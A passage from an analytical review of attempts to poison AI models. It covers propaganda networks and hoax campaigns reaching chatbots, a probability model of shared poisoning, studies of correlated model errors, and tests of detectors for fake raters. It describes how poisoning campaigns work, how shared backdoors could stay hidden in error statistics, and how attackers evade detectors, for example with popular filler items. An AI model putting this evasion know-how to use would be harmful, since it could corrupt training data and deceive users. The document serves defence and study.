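| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two studies disagree far more about how often chatbots repeated the falsehoods than about how often they found Pravda articles. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, while a third of NewsGuard's prompts were deliberate attempts to get misinformation. NewsGuard's article gives only the combined result, so those prompts could in principle account for nearly all of the 33.55%. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning. But under NewsGuard's published rules, a response that calls the claim misinformation counts as a refutation, so Alyukov and colleagues go too far when they complain that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim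 with flagging it as disinformation.

Both studies mainly tested live search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, and no developer trains and releases a model that fast. In the later study, nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own ChatGPT rarely if ever linked to the network, so the search system seems to have mattered more than the model.

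### Grooming or gaps in the news

Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly unreliable pages and uses them. All 34 responses with Pravda links answered either NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. None answered the three questions about well-known claims, though the network publishes on those subjects too. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of questions.

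I would put less weight on this argument if "grooming" includes poisoning search results, because even a low-effort attack should work where there is a gap in coverage. Someone could create false stories precisely because nobody else covers the subject, and then both explanations would be true. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely here because the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and doesn't concentrate on gaps. An article on Lawfare argues that some of the false answers are side effects of widely spread stories and others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

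A newer test suggests that chatbots now handle such questions fairly well. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

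These results don't show how much chatbots have improved since 2025, because NPR used no hostile prompts and the stories weren't specific to the Pravda network. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This finding fits the data-void explanation, but the tools would also make more errors if someone had supplied the dubious sources on purpose.

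### Propaganda in training data

None of these tests shows whether the Pravda network has changed a trained model. To find out, researchers would need to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

Russian propaganda reaches the corpora that developers share. The Latvian company Tilde built a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages from several public web corpora, including FineWeb 2 and CulturaX. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team blocked websites with links to propaganda and still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Many of the deleted documents were presumably harmless, so the 5% doesn't measure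 the amount of propaganda. Tilde's filtering protects only its own model, and other developers who use the same corpora have to do their own.

Wikipedia could be another route. According to Ridl, Viginum documented systematic insertion of links to Pravda sites into Wikipedia articles. A link might make the site look more reputable to a search engine, though it wouldn't by itself carry a false claim into a training corpus.

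### Poison Fountain and the Reddit group

Other campaigns state their aims openly. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, wants to damage AI models because its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. These links lead AI companies' crawlers to computer code full of logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

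The project targets training data, but there is no evidence that it has affected any model. Nobody has reported testing any developer's system for such effects, and Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to filter the material out. The project's task is also harder than planting a backdoor, because general damage to a model seems to depend on what share of its training data is poisoned, and public code already contains plenty of accidental bugs. Developers can also visit the links and use what they find to train a filter.

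The Reddit campaign had a small but visible result. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a group with 46,000 followers whose members post false stories for AI systems to pick up. One story claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, after a bite from a vice president who had himself died at 205. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Trump had died of rabies when users asked, but it no longer does.

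AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the story, but the summary most likely drew on posts that the search engine had just found. The report names only this one product, so it isn't evidence that several developers' systems repeated the story. It also doesn't establish how many posts were needed or how many people saw the false answer. A data void may have helped here too, since news outlets seldom report that a living person hasn't died. Reddit told AdNews that it hadn't acted against the group because the group's posts were clearly satire.

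A journalist's experiment comes closer to showing one false source affecting several companies at once. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes making a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. The journalist writes that leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, so short a delay means that the chatbots found the page by searching, not from training data. Also, no other page was likely to answer the same question.

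### Whether anyone has poisoned several developers' models

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a single deliberate poisoning that altered several developers' trained models. The confirmed effects of the campaigns above are all either effects on live search or can't be distinguished from them.

The closest evidence concerns text that nobody is known to have written for AI systems. In a study of "institutional influence" over the production of training data, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64% of the total, matched text from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

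Commercial models had evidently been trained on such text. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they produced the second half 3% to 10% of the time. On his site solomonmg, co-author Solomon Messing reports substantially higher rates for newer models. Waight and colleagues also asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, the affected models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

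To test whether state media could cause this, Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 additional pretraining on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The link to commercial models is less certain, because their developers' data is secret and other Chinese text may also be more favourable to the government than English text is. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that one kind of source can bias several companies' models in the same direction. Unlike an attacker with a comment bot, a state that controls the press can supply a large share of what is written about its leaders.

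The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, since most commercial developers don't publish their training data and a backdoor is hard to notice. Researchers could look for future cases by publishing harmless invented facts on pages that crawlers visit, then questioning later models with web search turned off. The hot-dog championship would have been a good test, but people have since written about it as a hoax, so a model that knows the story may have learned it from that coverage.

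## Whether models from different developers fail together

No one has confirmed a case in which one poisoning altered several developers' models, so estimates of the danger rest on theory and indirect evidence. A short probability calculation shows how much a shared source could matter. Researchers have also measured how often different companies' models make the same ordinary mistakes, but they disagree about what the measurements mean.

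### A common-cause calculation

Suppose that k developers use the same source, and that in any given year someone poisons it with probability c. If that happens, each developer releases a faulty model with probability u. If it doesn't, each still does so with probability q, for unrelated reasons. If chance alone decides which developers fail in each case, the probability that all of them fail in the same year is

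P(all fail) = c × u^k + (1 − c) × q^k

Nobody has measured c or u for a real source, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With c = 2%, u = 50%, q = 1% and four developers, the first term is 0.02 × 0.5^4 = 0.00125 and the second is about one in 100 million. The probability that all four fail is therefore about 0.125%, or once in 800 years.

Each developer's own failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.98%. If four developers failed independently at that rate, all four would fail together about once in 6.5 million years. The shared source makes this some 8,000 times as likely, but a developer who knew only its own failure rate couldn't tell the two situations apart. The gap widens quickly with the number of developers:

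| Developers | All fail, shared source | All fail, independent at 1.98% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.039% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.00078% | 320 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 0.000015% | 8,100 |

The result is very sensitive to u, because the formula raises it to the power k. With u = 10%, the chance that all four fail drops to 0.0002%, about 100 times the independent figure. Uneven effects, like those in the experiments that gave one poisoned dataset to several models, also reduce this chance. If the four developers' values of u were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%, the average would still be 50%, but the chance that all four fail would be 0.038%.

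The huge ratio also depends on assuming that ordinary failures are independent. If all four developers instead had a 0.1% chance of failing together in a year without poisoning, perhaps because they tend to make the same mistakes, the possibility of poisoning would raise the total to about 0.22%, little more than double. Judging how much poisoning adds therefore requires knowing how often models fail together without it.

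### A shared tool that leaves everyone worse off

*Monoculture*, in which many actors rely on the same component, can do harm even if nobody attacks the component. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, whose true value neither firm can see. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

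For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings are random and follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. A human evaluator with a factor of 0.5 puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm, with a factor of 0.46, does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the candidate each firm hires.

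| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.229 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both switch, both end up slightly worse off than before. When they share a ranking, the firm that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With separate evaluators, it often gets its own evaluator's first choice.

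The general theorem has two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be worth more on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt and that would leave them worse off.

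The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two, so it does as well with its own evaluator as it would if both firms used the algorithm. By the second condition, it would do even better with its own evaluator if its rival also switched back to a less accurate human. Both firms would therefore gain if they both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is then made very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both would still be better off if neither did.

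An accurate enough algorithm would help both firms, and the loss in the example is only about 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on such losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can match or beat a variety of separate ones if it combines the results of several algorithms.

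The theorem doesn't apply directly to training data, because two developers can use the same dataset without taking anything from each other. But the developers' incentives are similar. Each has good reason to pick the best dataset available, and none suffers all the harm if everyone picks the same one and it turns out to be faulty.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They then used regression to find which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement.

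| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

On HELM, accuracy had a much larger effect than a shared developer on how often two models gave the same wrong answer, so a customer who buys two good models from rival companies may get less variety than they expect. The agreement between some pairs is hard to explain. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

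In the same study, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. In a simulated market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had picked applicants at random. Some of those who got no interviews may have been unsuitable.

Agreement between wrong answers doesn't reveal how often both models are wrong in the first place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for that:

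both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted a false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With a second type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

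The formula helps explain why. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. A small difference in accuracy can cancel that gain.

### Three models that forecast alike

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports much higher correlations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an event would happen before a certain date. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

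The questions were resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Removing them raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This check would miss questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen.

A larger problem is that every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. If two programs independently picked a random number between 0 and 1 for each question, and half the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75 even though their forecasts were unrelated. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research and may not be comparable.

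The accuracy of Metaculus users suggests a rough baseline for the correlation between the models' errors. The users' combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, while the models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If each model's forecast had been the crowd's forecast plus independent random noise, the correlation would have been about 0.5. It was 0.77, which suggests that the models share some mistakes. However, the crowd may have had newer information, and models that all lacked the same news would tend to err in the same direction.

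Some of the shared mistakes may come from human writing. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", most of all on technology questions, as human forecasters had done before the launch of ChatGPT. The models' bias and the earlier human bias had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics, but with so few topics this could be a coincidence.

### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to work out how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each answer four questions. In one case, all three miss question 1, and each also misses a different one of the remaining questions alone. In another case, no model misses question 1, and a different pair misses each of the other three. In both cases, each model misses two questions and each pair shares exactly one miss, as expected by chance. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions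 in the first case and on none in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the failures of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen suggests that some problems cause every model to fail at once, which corresponds to the common-cause formula with u = 100%.

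The test itself could also be the cause. A wrong answer key would make every good model appear to fail, as it did on dozens of MMLU questions, and 17 problems are few enough for such errors to matter. The question format also made a large difference. On the science test GPQA, there was no multiple-choice question that all the models missed, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on ten of them. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will probably guess correctly, so a multiple-choice test can hide a weakness that all the models share.

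### Hard questions can look like a shared fault

Models can fail together without having anything in common except the test. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Each model gets an easy question wrong 5% of the time and a hard one 80% of the time, and no model's errors affect another's. Every model then has an overall error rate of 20%, so a calculation based only on accuracy predicts that two models will both be wrong on 4 of the 100 questions. The true expected number is

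80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.8² = 13

Hard questions alone produce a correlation of 0.56 between the two models' errors, by the same common-cause formula with c = 20%, u = 80% and q = 5%. The same right and wrong answers could come from 20 hard questions or from 20 easy ones on a subject where a shared source had been poisoned.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to earlier measurements. They argue that analysts can't call agreement between models "too much" until they choose a baseline for how much agreement to expect from independent models. Garg and Raghavan are well placed to make this argument, since Garg worked on the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan on the hiring theorem.

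They reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a baseline from educational testing:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

The function Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A higher d means an easier item, and the parameter a measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and looked for correlations between models in what was left. When they gave every item the same d, the models appeared strongly correlated. When they let d vary between items, most of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly negatively correlated.

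The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, they found little excess correlation. As they added other companies' models, the measured correlation among the same OpenAI models rose. If every model in a group misses a question, the question looks hard, and only a correct answer from a model outside the group can reveal that the group shares a weakness. Monoculture therefore becomes harder to measure as more models share the same weaknesses.

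Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so no one can tell from the data alone which baseline is right. In the Hugging Face data, models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect their developer and model family rather than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture, but they leave the question open for HELM.

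Test format can also create misleading patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

There is also evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answers, rather than by the models' own errors. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by a hundred people. The task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

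Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty as people experience it accounted for little of the original figure. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. By a standard formula, the nine models together were worth only about two independent voters:

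9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Sentences that people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. About half of the errors that all nine models shared were cases where the models predicted a contradiction and most people saw none. This tendency could come from similar training data, but Kohli did not trace its source.

### From ordinary errors to planted ones

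A baseline that corrects for difficulty could hide the effects of poisoning. Jo and colleagues estimated a separate difficulty for every answer option. If poison led most models to choose the same wrong option, their method would treat that option as naturally tempting and remove the agreement from the results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models in pairs, using the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how much agreement to expect from each pair. This is a sensible way to allow for tempting answers, but it would also hide a fault shared by all 38 models.

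A strange error that several models share is better evidence of a common source than a high correlation between their errors, because the difficulty of the questions is unlikely to explain it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) investigates one such error, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". It arose when someone digitised two papers from the 1950s and the software joined words from neighbouring columns. Decades later it appeared in Iranian papers, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

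Snoswell and colleagues gave models passages from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Nobody planted the term, but it seems to have reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the same flawed text. The prompts came from the papers where the error began, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would use the term in ordinary answers.

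Even clear evidence of common exposure wouldn't show that a planted fault would spread equally. Models can share an ordinary error because thousands of pages repeat it, or because none of them has learned the right answer. An attacker's text, unlike missing knowledge, has to get past each developer's filters and post-training. The value of u in the common-cause formula therefore has to come from experiments that expose several developers' training methods to the same poison, not from high error correlations. The correlations also can't be used to estimate c, which depends on what attackers attempt and how often they get in.

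Low correlations between models' errors wouldn't rule out a shared backdoor either. Suppose two models each get 10% of requests wrong, independently, and someone plants the same backdoor in both, with a trigger that appears in one request in 10,000. Both models then fail every time the trigger appears, but the correlation between their errors rises by only about 0.001.

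## Tests of methods for detecting coordinated poisoning

A backdoor that several models share may not show up in their error rates on ordinary requests, so a defender has to look for poison in the data or for planted behaviour in the finished model. Researchers on recommender systems started looking for poisoned data long before other researchers did. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts usually fills them in using the same method, which can leave a pattern across the accounts even if each one looks plausible alone.

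### Flagging raters who fit no pattern

Some early detectors learned from labelled examples of fake profiles. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors needed a lot of training data and had low precision, meaning that many of the accounts they flagged were genuine. He proposed methods that need no labels. The best known, which he published with Wolfgang Nejdl in 2009, uses principal component analysis, a technique for finding the few patterns behind most of the variation in a table of numbers. It has four steps:

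1. Standardise each user's ratings, so that generous and harsh raters become comparable.
2. Calculate how far each pair of users' ratings rise and fall together.
3. Find the main components. Each is a set of weights, one per user, that captures as much of this shared variation as possible.
4. Add up the squares of each user's weights in the first few components, and flag the users with the smallest totals.

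In this made-up example, the fake account gives film D the top rating and rates the other films without any real taste.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Weight in first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.59 |
| Fake | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | −0.05 |

Ann's and Ben's ratings have a correlation of 0.8, and Cat's have a correlation of −0.9 with both. The fake's correlations with the three are only −0.28, 0.28 and 0.14. Its squared weight is therefore about 0.003, while each real rater's is above 0.3. Cat is safe despite disagreeing with the other two, because such consistent disagreement is also a pattern. (A real system would use two or three components. In a table this small, the second would consist mostly of the fake.)

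In real data, the choice of films matters as well as the ratings. Genuine users mostly rate popular films, so they have many films in common. A fake user that picks its filler films at random has few in common with anyone, which keeps its weights low.

### What defeats the method

In *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, Shams and Leith (2023) tested the method on three sets of film ratings. Fake accounts made up 5% of users, and each rated 10% of the films. The table shows the share of fake accounts the method caught in average attacks, by the attacker's choice of filler films.

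| Fillers chosen from | MovieLens, 943 users | MovieLens, 6,040 users | Netflix, 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60% by popularity | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Top 40% | 58% | 31% | 98% |
| Top 20% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Top 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who knows which films are popular can therefore evade detection completely. Cheng and Hurley had already argued in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) that fake profiles can vary enough to avoid this kind of detector and still do harm.

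Even the 100% figures overstate how well the method works, because it only ranks users by how suspicious they look, and someone has to decide how many to flag. Shams and Leith flagged 10%. In the smallest dataset, that is about 99 accounts, of which at most 47 can be fake, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to real people even if the ranking were perfect.

Shams and Leith's own detector examines the target instead of the raters. The recommender they studied represents each film as a list of numbers. The detector measures how far each new block of ratings moves those numbers, and rejects the block if the shift is unusually large. It caught every average attack under the conditions in the table. When the fakes gave the target four stars instead of five and used popular fillers, it still caught 86% of average attacks on the two MovieLens datasets, but only 60% to 65% of random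 ones. It also needs 20 to 25 trustworthy ratings of the film from each group of users before it can start.

Detectors also often miss small attacks. Yang (2015), in *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, reviewed earlier detectors and found that many did poorly when there were few fake users or each rated few items. Shams and Leith's detector failed when fakes made up less than 1% of users. Shams and Leith consider this acceptable because so few fakes barely affect the target's ratings. That may be true of their recommender and of films with many ratings, but in Lam and Riedl's experiment 25 fakes, or 0.3% of users, raised one algorithm's predictions by one point.

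A third problem arises when the attackers don't work together. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Unorganized Malicious Attacks Detection*, consider sellers who each use a few fake profiles against a different rival. No common recipe links these profiles. The paper's alternative splits the table of ratings into three parts:

observed ratings = real tastes + attacks + noise

The method assumes that a few underlying factors explain real tastes, that attacks are rare but large, and that noise is small. It treats any user with a nonzero entry in the part of the data attributed to attacks as a suspect. Manipulation on the web probably looks more like many separate campaigns than a single shilling campaign, since many companies and causes promote themselves there at once.

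### SemanticShield

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a newer detector, also uses information about the items. It first picks out users who are suspiciously similar to another user or who choose unusually many unpopular items. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions of everything each suspect chose to assess whether a real person would have such a history. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for this step by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a fake user than for flagging a real one.

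They tested it on films, news articles and clothing, with one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. The table shows the share of fake users caught, then the share of genuine users flagged by mistake, both averaged over six kinds of attack.

| | Principal components | Llama-3-70B, no special training | SemanticShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 21.4%, 16.8% | 92.7%, 0.72% | 100%, 0.07% |
| News | 34.2%, 44.2% | 86.1%, 0.97% | 99.4%, 0.24% |
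| Clothing | 26.4%, 31.7% | 91.6%, 2.29% | 99.7%, 0.51% |

On news and clothing, the principal-component method did worse here than random selection would have, flagging a larger share of genuine users than of fakes. Shams and Leith report that the same method was almost flawless across a range of attack sizes, so its performance evidently depends heavily on the data, the attack and the settings.

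SemanticShield's training data included fakes made by the same six methods, which helps to explain its near-perfect scores. But it also caught 97% to 100% of fakes made by two methods it hadn't seen, and the untrained Llama model did well without any labelled fakes. It is less certain how well the detector would work if attackers knew about it, because none of the eight attacks was designed to fool a detector that reads titles. Attackers could give each fake a believable history, as the segmented attack on horror fans did almost by accident.

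### When one rater in a thousand is fake

A detector that looks accurate in a test can be wrong most of the time in practice, because fakes are rare. If a fraction f of raters are fake, and the detector catches a fraction d of them and wrongly flags a fraction a of the genuine ones, then

share of flagged raters who are fake = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

Suppose one rater in a thousand is fake, and a detector catches every fake but also wrongly flags 1% of genuine raters. Among 100,000 raters, it would flag all 100 fakes and 999 genuine people, so only 9% of the flagged accounts would be fake. That share would rise to 59% with SemanticShield's false-alarm rate on films (0.07%) and to 16% with its rate on clothing (0.51%).

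These numbers are realistic for a leaderboard. In the simulation described earlier, moving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model to first took 450 accounts, which would be slightly fewer than one in a thousand of the 477,322 recorded users. A method with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 4,770 honest voters to catch those 450.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged raters. Banning thousands of honest people would be unacceptable. Quietly leaving 1% of honest votes out of a leaderboard would do little harm if they were a random 1%, but this kind of detector flags people with unusual preferences, so the omitted votes would not be random. An operator could also run a second check on the flagged accounts. If that check also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, only about 10 of the 999 genuine people would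 still be flagged, and 91% of the accounts that failed both checks would be fake. The second check would clear far fewer genuine people if it also looked for unusual preferences.

### Preference data

To use the principal-component method on preference data, a developer needs to know which annotator gave each score, and the annotators need to have judged many of the same samples. Companies that pay annotators can record who gave each score, although public datasets often leave this out. Getting enough overlap between annotators is harder. If HelpSteer3's 40,476 samples had been divided randomly among 400 people, with four people judging each sample, any two of them would have had only about three samples in common, too few for a correlation to be of much use.

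A developer could fix this by giving every annotator the same few hundred samples. Google's DICES dataset has roughly this structure, with over a hundred people judging the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so researchers could add simulated dishonest annotators to it and see whether the method finds them. No such test appears to have been published. The shared samples would have to look like the others, or a dishonest annotator could answer them honestly and cheat on the rest. Annotators' answers to the shared samples could also provide the track record that an influence limiter needs.

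A developer can check the preference pairs instead of the people who rated them. Shi and colleagues, whose experiments with flipped safety labels appear earlier, also used their method to clean data. They found 32 features in a reward model that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. They then scored each preference pair by how much more strongly the preferred answer showed the safe features, and how much less strongly it showed the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did. Deleting the pairs with the lowest scores and retraining made the reward model better at judging safety.

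The test used ordinary bad labels, but the method should probably work on flipped ones too, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score. The pairs that do the most damage when flipped would then move from the top of the list to the bottom. This assumes that the features come from a model trained on clean labels, since a reward model trained on the poisoned data may have learned to treat the wrong features as safe. The method also requires the developer to know what kind of harm to look for, and it would do nothing about pairs that promote a product.

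### Leaderboards

A leaderboard operator has voter accounts or a substitute, such as network addresses. But the record used in the Chatbot Arena simulations averages only 3.5 votes per user, spread over more than 100 models and thousands of possible match-ups. Most voters share no match-up with most others, so their votes can't be correlated. The method might work for the few people who vote hundreds of times, but an attacker can stay out of that group by spreading votes over more accounts. The researchers who simulated attacks on the Arena tested simpler statistical checks on individual voters, with mixed results, as described earlier.

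Operators also have no reliable list of past fakes to test a detector on. *Distortion as a Validation Criterion in the Identification of Suspicious Reviews* (Wu, Greene and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test that doesn't need one. People write fake reviews to change rankings, so deleting fakes should change a ranking more than deleting other reviews. The researchers studied 29,799 TripAdvisor reviews of Irish hotels and treated a positive review as suspicious if its author had written no others. They then deleted a hotel's suspicious reviews and measured how much the ranking of hotels changed, compared with deleting a similar number of positive reviews from hotels of similar size.

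For half of the 20 most suspicious hotels, deleting the suspicious reviews made no more difference than deleting reviews at random. At one of them, 101 of 121 reviews were suspicious, but the rest were positive too, and the researchers thought the hotel might have been asking happy guests to post. They also added invented hotels with three real reviews and varying numbers of fake ones. Hotels with ten or more fake reviews ranked among the 20 most suspicious, a hotel with five ranked 29th of 849, and a hotel with two was not detected.

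An operator could run the same check on a group of suspicious votes for one AI model, but a large change would show only that the votes affected the ranking, not that they were dishonest. In one Chatbot Arena sample, deleting two votes was enough to replace the top model, and there is no evidence that either vote was dishonest.

### Websites

The same approach could treat websites as raters and claims as items. Someone would first have to extract the claims from billions of pages and work out which pages support or dispute each one. Language models could do this for a limited subject, but no standard dataset of this kind seems to exist, and none of the detector papers above tries the approach on websites.

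The principal-component method would also have particular trouble with websites that copy each other. It relies on the main components representing real tastes, but a large enough group of identical raters forms its own main component. If the small table above had four copies of the fake instead of one, the copies would dominate the first component and the method would flag Ann, Ben and Cat. Similarly, the Pravda network could look like a normal body of opinion on any subject that few other sites cover.

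SemanticShield's first stage, which flags accounts that are too similar to each other, suits this case better, but it would also flag hundreds of local newspapers that print the same agency reports. Developers who remove duplicate text already get some of the benefit without having to decide who is honest.

### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

Instead of identifying fakes, an operator can count votes in a way that makes them less useful. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the algorithm, which X has made public, predicts each rating as

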